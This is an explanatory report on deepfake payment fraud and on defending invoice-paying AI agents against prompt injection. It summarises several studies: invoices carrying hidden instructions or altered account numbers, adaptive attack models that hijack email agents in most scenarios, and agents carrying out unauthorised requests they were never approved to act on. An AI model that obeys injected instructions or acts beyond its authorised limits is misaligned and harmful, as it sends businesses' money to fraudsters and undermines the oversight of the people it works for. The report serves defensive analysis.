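Checking payee names against accounts would probably not have stopped these transfers, because the fraudsters supplied the companies' names along with their accounts. Delaying every payment might not have helped either. If Williams is right, the alarm came from a bank that had already received money, so the delay would have postponed the alarm too. Pausing for two days after the first transfer might have worked better. If the Portuguese bank had reacted the same way to that transfer alone, about €90 million would have stayed at Fideuram.

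The simplest check was to call Intesa's chief executive on the number the chairman already had. The real chief executive knew there was no such deal and had the authority to say so.

### A wire that the back office stopped

In November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people accused of taking about $129 million from companies in a similar way. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an accounting employee allegedly received an email about a confidential transaction from someone posing as the chief executive. A phone or video call followed, with an AI imitation of the chief executive's voice and sometimes image. The employee was then told to contact a lawyer, whom the group also impersonated, for instructions on where to send the money. No court has tested these allegations.

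Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* examines the indictment. The group allegedly used the names of real lawyers at large firms, so an employee who looked one up would find a real person. A handwritten script for the supposed lawyer's call included an answer for employees who asked whether anyone else had signed a confidentiality agreement: the chief executive had expected the question, and nobody else had signed yet. An employee who then consulted a colleague would feel that they were going behind the chief executive's back.

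In October 2024, an employee at a major New York investment bank authorised a wire transfer after an approach of this kind. The group tried to steal about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped the transfer. A month later, according to prosecutors, the same method cost a Rhode Island bank about $2.68 million.

The indictment does not explain why the back office stepped in. Staff may have phoned someone, noticed an odd destination or found a missing form, so the case is not direct evidence for call-backs. It does show the value of letting someone stop a payment after the authorised person has approved it, especially someone who has not spoken to the fraudsters. The case does not show how often this works, because the group allegedly targeted thousands of companies and only a few outcomes are public.

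### Making a call and receiving one

Il Post notes that recordings from interviews, conferences and company videos can be enough to clone a voice. A familiar voice on an incoming call is therefore weak evidence of who is calling. The caller also chooses when to call and what story to tell, and can fake the number shown on the screen.

A call from the buyer to the supplier is much harder to fake than an incoming one. When the buyer hangs up and dials the number on file, the telephone network connects the call to whoever holds that number. Even a criminal who can imitate the supplier's finance director perfectly would have to take over the number, divert its calls or have an accomplice at the supplier. Criminals sometimes manage this, but it takes more than a stolen email password.

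Moving to a richer channel, such as video, doesn't help if the sender of the request arranges it. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were AI-generated fakes, according to Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, and the employee approved 15 transfers worth about $25 million. The employee had been suspicious of the first message, according to Il Post, but the video call from the same people removed that doubt.

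A fixed rule also makes the call less awkward, because an employee who has to call back about every changed account is following procedure, not accusing the boss of being an impostor. Brinsa adds that the company should support an employee who holds a payment even when the caller turns out to be the real chief executive.

### What an agent must not do itself

In an agent pipeline, verifying a change outside the channel it arrived in has to be a compulsory step, because the money may be gone before anyone sees the request. Bank of America's *How organizations combat business email compromise* recommends an alert workforce as the best defence, which is reasonable advice for a company where people read the emails.

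Eftsure recommends independent confirmation whenever somebody adds a payee or changes a payee's bank details, whether the request came from a person, an email, an invoice or an agent. It also recommends keeping checks on the payee, amount and timing outside the agent and its workflow. Eftsure sells payment verification, so it benefits from this advice, but following it would have helped in the cases above.

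An accounts-payable agent that has read a change request must not supply the contact details used to verify it, judge the answer or release the money.

If the agent supplies the contact details, it may copy them from the doctored invoice. If it judges the answer, it may dismiss a warning. For example, if the supplier's bookkeeper says, "We haven't changed banks, as far as I know," an agent that has already accepted the new details, or still has an injected instruction in its context, might decide that the bookkeeper is out of date. And if the agent can release the money without a recorded confirmation, an attacker only has to persuade it to skip the call.

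With these jobs separated, the €40,000 payment could work like this:

1. Ordinary software compares the invoice's account number with the supplier file, finds a difference and blocks the payment.
2. The software takes a phone number from a protected record that the agent cannot edit and that predates the invoice.
3. An employee who has not taken part in the email thread rings the supplier's finance office and asks it to read out the account number.
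4. The employee types the number into a separate form.
5. The software compares the form with the payment order and releases the payment only if the two numbers are identical.

The agent can still do most of the work, including matching the invoice to the purchase order and preparing the payment. It can also open the case for the employee, as long as it doesn't write the question. If the agent wrote in a summary that the supplier "confirmed its move by email and just needs a quick check", that could influence the caller just as the original email influenced the agent.

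Adding a second agent does not make the check independent if it reads the same records as the first. If a criminal has already changed the supplier's stored account number, ten agents comparing the invoice with that record will all find a match, even if each uses a different model, because the error is in the record. A second agent may still be worth having to catch copying mistakes and bad arithmetic.

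The supplier may also use an agent to answer its phone. A call to the right number then reaches the right company, but the accuracy of the answer depends on which record the agent checks. If the agent looks up the account number in the mailbox that the criminal controls, it may confirm the criminal's account. The buyer and supplier should agree in advance which people or agents may confirm account details, and whoever answers should check the supplier's own finance records.

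The buyer also needs evidence that the call took place. Eftsure advises companies to record what an agent does at the boundary of the system rather than rely on the agent's own report. For a call-back, the phone system's log would be better evidence than an agent's note that the supplier confirmed the details.

### Credential changes and software releases

The same four conditions apply to other high-stakes steps, though the channel and the person who answers are different.

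| Step | Channel set up before the request | Who answers | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a supplier's bank account | The phone number on file | The supplier's finance office | The new account number |
| Changing an account's email address | The old address or a linked device | The account's owner | The new email address |
| Publishing a software release | A developer's own device, outside the build system | A developer who did not start the release | The hash of the exact files |

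When Meta's support assistant changed the email addresses on Instagram accounts, a confirmation request sent to the old address or the owner's phone would have reached the rightful owner. A code sent to the new address would have proved only that the attacker controlled that address. Owners who have lost access to their old address need another method they set up earlier, such as printed recovery codes. If they have none, the platform must either lock out an honest owner or accept weaker evidence.

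Khilnani recommends dual custody for deciding who may use a company's internal systems and banking portals, as well as for payments. Without dual custody over access, an intruder could add a user to serve as his own second approver.

A software release should require more than a publishing credential. The intruder who published the unauthorized version of Cline had a valid one. If the registry had also required a developer to approve the release on a separate device, the intruder would have had to deceive that developer or take over the device as well. The developer would need to approve the hash of the files, not just a version number.

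A developer cannot tell from a hash alone whether a program has been tampered with, so a second computer can independently build the program from the same source code. If the build process is repeatable, both computers should produce files with the same hash, and a difference may reveal tampering on one of them. This does not catch malicious code in the source itself, since both computers would include it in the build, so somebody still has to review the source.

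### When a check pays for itself

Checking costs time, so a company needs to decide which payments justify it. A check is worth its cost when:

p × L × q > C

Here p is the probability that the request is fraudulent, L is the loss if the company pays it, q is the probability that the check catches the fraud, and C is the cost of the check, including the cost of any delay to legitimate payments.

In October 2026, criminals sent financial controllers invoices for $88,000. If a call to verify one of these invoices costs $20 in staff time and catches 90% of frauds (both figures are invented), it pays for itself when the probability of fraud exceeds 20 ÷ (88,000 × 0.9), or about one in 4,000. If the company expects to recover 38% of its money, the share that British businesses recovered in 2025, its expected loss falls to $54,560 and the threshold rises to about one in 2,500.

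Whether a request passes that threshold depends on what prompts the check. If two in every 200 announced changes of bank details are fraudulent, as in the earlier example, p is 1%, and a $20 call about an $88,000 payment prevents an expected loss of $792. If the company called about every payment of that size, p would be far lower. At the 0.003% fraud rate for European credit transfers, each call would prevent an expected loss of only about $2.40. Call-backs make sense for new payees and changed accounts, but much less sense for routine payments to an account the company has already verified.

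For changed accounts, the call is worth making even if the invented 90% catch rate is far too high. If it caught only one fraud in ten, it would still prevent an expected loss of $88, over four times its cost. This matters because there is little published evidence on how often call-backs succeed.

With the original assumptions and p at 1%, a call pays for itself when the potential loss, L, is above about $2,200. A call can also be worthwhile for smaller invoices, because a false account number stays in the supplier's record until somebody notices. Arlington lost four monthly payments to the same diversion. For a monthly invoice, L should include every payment likely to go out before the supplier complains.

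Micropayments, by contrast, are too small to justify individual review. At the $0.007 median payment and $1 review cost in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a review that stopped a fraud would save less than a cent. Reviewing the seller once would be cheaper, but with a 1% chance of fraud and a 90% chance of catching it, a $1 review would break even only after about 16,000 payments. An automatic limit on what the agent can spend with each seller is a better control for payments this small.

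### Who bears the loss?

The formula counts the company's own loss, which also depends on whether a bank has to refund the money. RUSI considers a very small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays. UK rules provide two routes to a refund, but neither clearly applies to this case.

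One route covers unauthorised payments. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer agreed to it, and a payer can agree in advance. The bank could argue that the business agreed when it gave the agent authority to settle invoices. The business could reply that it never agreed to payments based on instructions hidden in an invoice. RUSI finds the rules unclear on how far advance consent extends, and distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider freedom to choose recipients.

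The other route is mandatory reimbursement for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks somebody into sending money. The rules took effect in October 2024, and a business this small would qualify. Sakharova, in *The PSR's new fraud refund rules*, gives the limit as £85,000, payable within five days. But the rules define the fraud as manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and RUSI notes that they don't explain what happens when the target is software.

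The buyer in the €40,000 example is probably too large for mandatory reimbursement. It would also struggle to claim that the payment was unauthorised if the criminal had only changed the account number on the invoice, because the agent would have followed the buyer's instructions. Limiting the agent's written authority to verified accounts might strengthen the claim, since the buyer would not have agreed to a payment to any other account. The bank could still object that it could not have known about that limit.

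Lawyers agree that there is a gap but emphasise different ways to address it. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might borrow from the reimbursement rules, under which the sending bank or payment firm refunds the consumer in most cases. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects new rules on consent and liability because the existing authentication requirements assume that a person starts each payment. An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) focuses more on AI developers, who often fall outside strict liability (responsibility without proof of fault). According to the analysis, losses could systematically fall on users and payment providers, and the EU's planned reforms would still not compensate purely financial losses.

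Contracts may not settle who is responsible for a wrong payment. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* lists the companies that may take part in one payment, including the AI provider, a wallet provider, the user's bank and the merchant. Each may describe itself in its contract as a limited technical intermediary, so that none accepts responsibility to the user. The American trade magazine Digital Transactions raises the same problem for a hijacked agent that makes a large transfer with valid credentials. In that case, the customer authorised the agent, and the bank could not tell the transfer from legitimate activity.

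*Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September that six major banks saw new fraud, privacy and payment risks in shopping agents. According to RUSI, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of "rogue agents" in October and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer" when they give outside agents access to their accounts. Banks have a financial interest in this debate, because they would have to pay for many of the losses if the reimbursement rules were extended to agents. Even so, a company has good reason to ask its bank in writing, before connecting an agent to its account, who would bear the loss if the agent paid a fraudster.

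## Which technical safeguards protect the decisive step?

A call-back can establish whether an account number is right, but only if the pipeline holds the payment until somebody makes the call. Software has to enforce that hold rather than let the agent decide when a request looks suspicious, because there is a good argument that no agent can judge this reliably.

### Why injection may be unavoidable

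Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reject the usual view of an attack as an instruction hidden in data. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The refund is proper only if the approval happened, and the wording is the same either way. An agent that ignored all such statements would be safe, but it would also refuse approved refunds.

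The argument has three premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context, such as who asked for it, whom it affects and who authorised it.
2. An attacker can make false statements about any of these.
3. When the agent has to decide, it cannot verify all of the statements.

Suppose the buyer's agent receives a notice of new bank details. The machine-parts supplier may really have changed banks, or a criminal may have sent an identical notice from the supplier's mailbox. Because the agent can't distinguish the two cases, it must pay the new account with the same probability, p, in both. It then pays a share p of the frauds and blocks a share 1 − p of the honest changes. More training can change p, but the two error rates always add up to 1. For example, an agent that pays only 10% of the frauds blocks 90% of the honest changes.

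The proof assumes that the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify, so the "always" in their title is too strong for an agent whose software checks with the supplier. They suggest several remedies, including cryptographic proof of who sent a message, asking the user, and a software layer that compares claims with outside records, but argue that each covers only some claims, while an attacker can invent new ones without limit. This is a serious problem for a general assistant but much less serious for a payment, because the account number determines where the money goes, and a company can insist on verifying that one value.

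### Evidence from an email assistant

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested their argument on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply or simply invited a reply. Two versions of the classifier Prompt Guard barely distinguished the two kinds. Given one email of each kind, they scored the one with the claim as more suspicious 43% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers received only the email, not what the user had authorised, so they lacked the information they needed.

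When the user asked only for a summary, the agent should not have replied to any emails. An agent running on Llama 3.3 replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it, so the claim was a smaller problem than the agent's general tendency to act. Meta-SecAlign, the version of Llama trained to resist injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

That training also seems to have made the model less likely to report attacks. Neither model sent anything in response to a separate set of 4,300 human-written injections. But when told to flag suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign only 54.6%. In an invoice pipeline, a missed flag could mean nobody calls the supplier to check.

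Attacks succeeded far more often when a second model could revise the emails. This model knew the agent's standing instructions and made three separate attempts at each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 revisions per attempt. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The best emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The agent had no independent record to consult, so these rates are weak evidence of how a pipeline that checks claims before acting would perform.

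Agents carried out fewer unauthorised requests when the user set clear limits. In another test, with no attacker, a colleague's email contained one request the user had authorised and one she had not. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user stated that messages to outsiders needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

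### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections reach the model through outside content such as emails, and they are the kind an accounts-payable agent mainly faces. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same gap between direct and indirect injections for an earlier model in August.

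If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts. But real attempts are not independent, and results for Anthropic's Claude models depend heavily on the test. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, a technology news site, and the other two come from a blog post by Digital Applied (2026) on Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.

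| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
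| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, virtually every attack on Opus 4.6 would have succeeded long before the 200th try. The actual success rate after 200 tries was 78.6%, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks however often the attacker repeated them. The screen-based results are more relevant than the coding ones to a company whose agent pays invoices by clicking through a banking website.

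Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and later models have improved. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Both developers released newer models in November, so the Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol results don't cover the latest models either.

Even perfect resistance to injection would not prevent payee substitution, which needs no injected instruction.

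### Separating reading from acting

A pipeline depends less on the model's resistance to prompt injection if the component that reads invoices cannot make payments. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof for a strict version of this idea. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, software permanently revokes every tool that an injection could use. Under these conditions, an injection can leak only what the same task would have disclosed anyway.

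The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that whether the model follows the injection does not depend on secret data or on which calls the software has refused. It covers data leaks, not redirected payments, but an agent cannot make payments with a revoked payment tool either. However, an agent that has to reply to an email after reading it loses the tool it needs. A system that refuses every request would also pass Dongol's security test, so a company has to measure separately how much work the system completes.

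An accounts-payable agent must read an invoice before paying it, so the company has to divide the job. One model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and fills in a form with fixed fields: supplier, order number, amount, due date and account number. A second component, which may be ordinary software, is authorized to pay but receives only the completed form.

Suppose the €40,000 invoice contains an injected instruction to send a second payment. The form has no field for a second payment, so the instruction never reaches the payment component. In Dongol's account of this design, an injection "can then only corrupt an answer". But the account number is one of the answers. If a criminal has changed it on the invoice, the reader copies the false number into the correct field, and the payment component receives a complete, ordinary form and pays the criminal €40,000.

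Separation also discards useful information. The supplier may have written that some parts arrived damaged and that the buyer should deduct €3,000. If the form has no field for this, the buyer would overpay, so the reader needs a way to send unusual invoices to an employee. The fields also need strict formats, such as a date or a valid account number, because a free-text field would again pass the sender's words to the payment component.

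### Tracking where each value came from

Software can give each value a label that records its source, and keep the label attached whenever the agent copies or uses the value. A policy then states which sources are good enough for which actions. For the €40,000 payment, it might work like this:

| Value | Source | Good enough for a payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Purchase order | Yes |
| €40,000 | Invoice, and it matches the purchase order | Yes |
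| Account number | Invoice only | No |

The policy for the account number can be very simple: **pay only if the account comes from the verified supplier record, and send any change to that record for independent confirmation.**

The first half of this rule stops the payment in the example, whether the false account number came from an injection, a doctored invoice or a copying mistake by the agent. It works however innocent the invoice looks, whereas a classifier such as AgentRedBench's guard depends on detecting suspicious text. If the account on the invoice differs from the one on record, the software should hold the payment rather than pay the old account without alerting anyone.

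The second half keeps unverified account numbers out of the record. A number that an agent copies from an email should keep its "email" label until an employee confirms it with the supplier.

This rule avoids the dilemma in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument. The agent doesn't have to decide how far to trust a notice of new bank details, because the notice cannot trigger a payment. Legitimate changes still go through after a delay.

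A payment can still go to the wrong account if the record was wrong from the start or the employee confirms a false number. A correct account number also doesn't show that the payment is due, so an agent could pay a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived.

The main technical difficulty is that every program along the way has to preserve the labels. Exporting the payments to a spreadsheet or sending them to another company may remove the labels. Values without a label should then count as unverified, which means more work for staff. The calls are cheap by comparison. With the invented figures used earlier, 200 changes a year at $20 a call would cost $4,000.

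### CaMeL and fixed plans

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, combined these ideas, and much of the later work builds on it. The agent plans its steps from the user's request before anything untrusted can influence the plan. Outside text can supply values for those steps but cannot add new ones. Labels on the values determine which tools may use them.

A fixed plan suits invoice payment better than most office work because the steps hardly vary. The plan could be to read each invoice, match it to a purchase order, fetch the account number from the supplier record and request payment. Text in an invoice could not add a transfer to those steps. However, if the plan took the account number from the invoice instead, an invoice with a false number would still send the payment to the wrong account.

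*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL alongside its own defence on a benchmark called SIREN. SIREN contains 949 attacks from AgentDojo that arrive in ordinary data, and 959 new ones in which a dishonest tool provider controls a tool's description, results or error messages. The agent can choose from 496 tools, some of them malicious.

| Model and defence | Success of attacks through data | Success of attacks through tools | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed safely during tool attacks |
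|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, no defence | 38.9% | 73.8% | 79.6% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Max with CaMeL | 0% | 25.3% | 46.8% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-Max with VIGIL | 0.3% | 8.1% | 74.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 16.7% | 58.9% | 65.3% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with CaMeL | 0% | 27.8% | 30.8% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with VIGIL | 0.2% | 12.0% | 40.8% | 18.5% |

CaMeL stopped every attack that arrived in data, as it was designed to do. About a quarter of the tool attacks succeeded, because the planner relies on the tools' descriptions and a malicious description can distort the plan before the agent reads any data. This weakness matters less to a company that uses a few tools it has vetted than to one whose agent picks tools from a public library.

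The loss of useful work is harder to accept. With no attack, CaMeL completed 46.8% of tasks on Qwen3-Max, while the undefended agent completed 79.6%. A fixed plan also cannot adapt when something goes wrong. In tests with false error messages, none of the attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 1% to 2% of the tasks. These results come from a team that developed a competing defence, and people who knew CaMeL well might have set it up better. A plan written for one repetitive job would probably also do better than plans generated for many different requests.

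### VIGIL: check the plan before acting

VIGIL tries to keep the agent flexible by letting it explore possible actions but checking them before any takes effect. Lin and colleagues call this "verify-before-commit", and it works in four steps:

1. A language model reads only the user's request and writes limits for the task. For example, an agent booking a trip may pay merchants but not private individuals.
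2. VIGIL rewrites tool descriptions and results in neutral language, keeping the facts but removing commands and false urgency.
3. The agent works out several possible courses of action without carrying them out.
4. A verifier, also a language model, asks whether a course of action stays within the limits and whether the user's request requires it. The agent acts only if both answers are yes, and otherwise tries another course.

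On Qwen3-Max, VIGIL cut the success rate of tool attacks from 73.8% to 8.1% and lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by only about five percentage points. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary task completion fell much further, from 65.3% to 40.8%. Lin and colleagues write that agents using VIGIL complete more than twice as much useful work under attack as those using fixed-plan defences. Compared with CaMeL, this holds on Qwen3-Max, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure is about 1.7 times. Even with VIGIL, the agent failed to complete the task safely in roughly three-quarters or more of the tool-attack cases.

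The researchers also tested VIGIL on Qwen3-Max with its parts removed one at a time. The verifier provided much of the security, and without it 45.1% of tool attacks succeeded. Removing the step that explores alternatives hardly changed attack success, but the share of tasks completed safely fell from 27.5% to 9.1%.

VIGIL needs extra computation to explore and check actions that the agent may never carry out. It reduces this computation over time by storing courses of action that have passed its checks. Both tested models date from 2025. The same team built the defence and the benchmark, so the results may not carry over to attacks the team did not think of.

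For the €40,000 invoice, the most important weakness is in the first step. Limits written only from a request to pay this month's invoices cannot identify the correct account, so paying the right invoice to the wrong account stays within those limits and appears to be what the user wanted. VIGIL would probably approve the payment unless the company added the supplier-record rule as a permanent limit. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that limits fixed at the start are less suited to tasks where new goals emerge from the data.

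### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

All of these defences can fail, so a company also needs to limit the damage. The table lists four common restrictions, none of which requires the software to detect an attack.

| Safeguard | Failure it stops | Failure it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow permissions.** The agent can draft payments but cannot release them or edit supplier records. | A hijacked agent sends money by itself | Someone else releases a false draft | More handovers between systems and people |
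| **Short-lived credentials.** The agent's access expires soon after each task. | Someone uses a stolen credential days later | Someone uses it before it expires | Work stops if the service that issues credentials fails |
| **Spending limits.** The payment system caps each payment and each day's total. | One very large loss, or a rapid series of payments | A false payment below the cap | Honest payments above the cap have to wait |
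| **Separate release environments.** The process that publishes software shares no machines, storage or credentials with agents that read outside text. | A hijacked agent tampers with a release | Harmful code that is already in the source | A second system to run and maintain |

These limits have to be built into the payment or release system. If they were only in the agent's instructions, they would depend on the model following them, and compliance varied widely in Leong's tests.

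With a daily spending cap of D, a company that takes n days to notice a problem can lose at most n × D. If the cap is €50,000 and the company takes three days, that is €150,000. But a single cap would allow the redirected €40,000 payment, because it is the same size as the genuine one. Separate caps for each supplier are more useful. The system could allow payments to a supplier's verified account up to the value of its open purchase orders, and block all payments to unverified accounts. A hijacked agent could then pay the machine-parts supplier early, but could not pay it more than the buyer had ordered or send the money to somebody else.

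Short-lived credentials would have helped in the Cline intrusion, where staff revoked the wrong credential. A credential that expired within an hour would have been useless by the time of the false release, even if no one had identified it as the one to revoke.

Narrow permissions did not protect Cline because, according to Khan, its bug-sorting agent shared a build system with the release process. A company therefore has to check an agent's tools and also which files, caches and machines the agent can change, and which more powerful processes will use them later. Running the agent in a separate environment from those processes removes the connection.

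Some consumer products now include similar restrictions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each of the company's always-on agents, called Dots, has its own computer and works with the apps the user chooses to connect. Users can set their own rules, and a separate check runs before the agent acts. The separate computer limits what the agent can tamper with directly, but the agent can still do damage through a connected account. A user who connects an email account but not a bank account prevents the agent from transferring money directly from the bank, but then has to make those payments personally.
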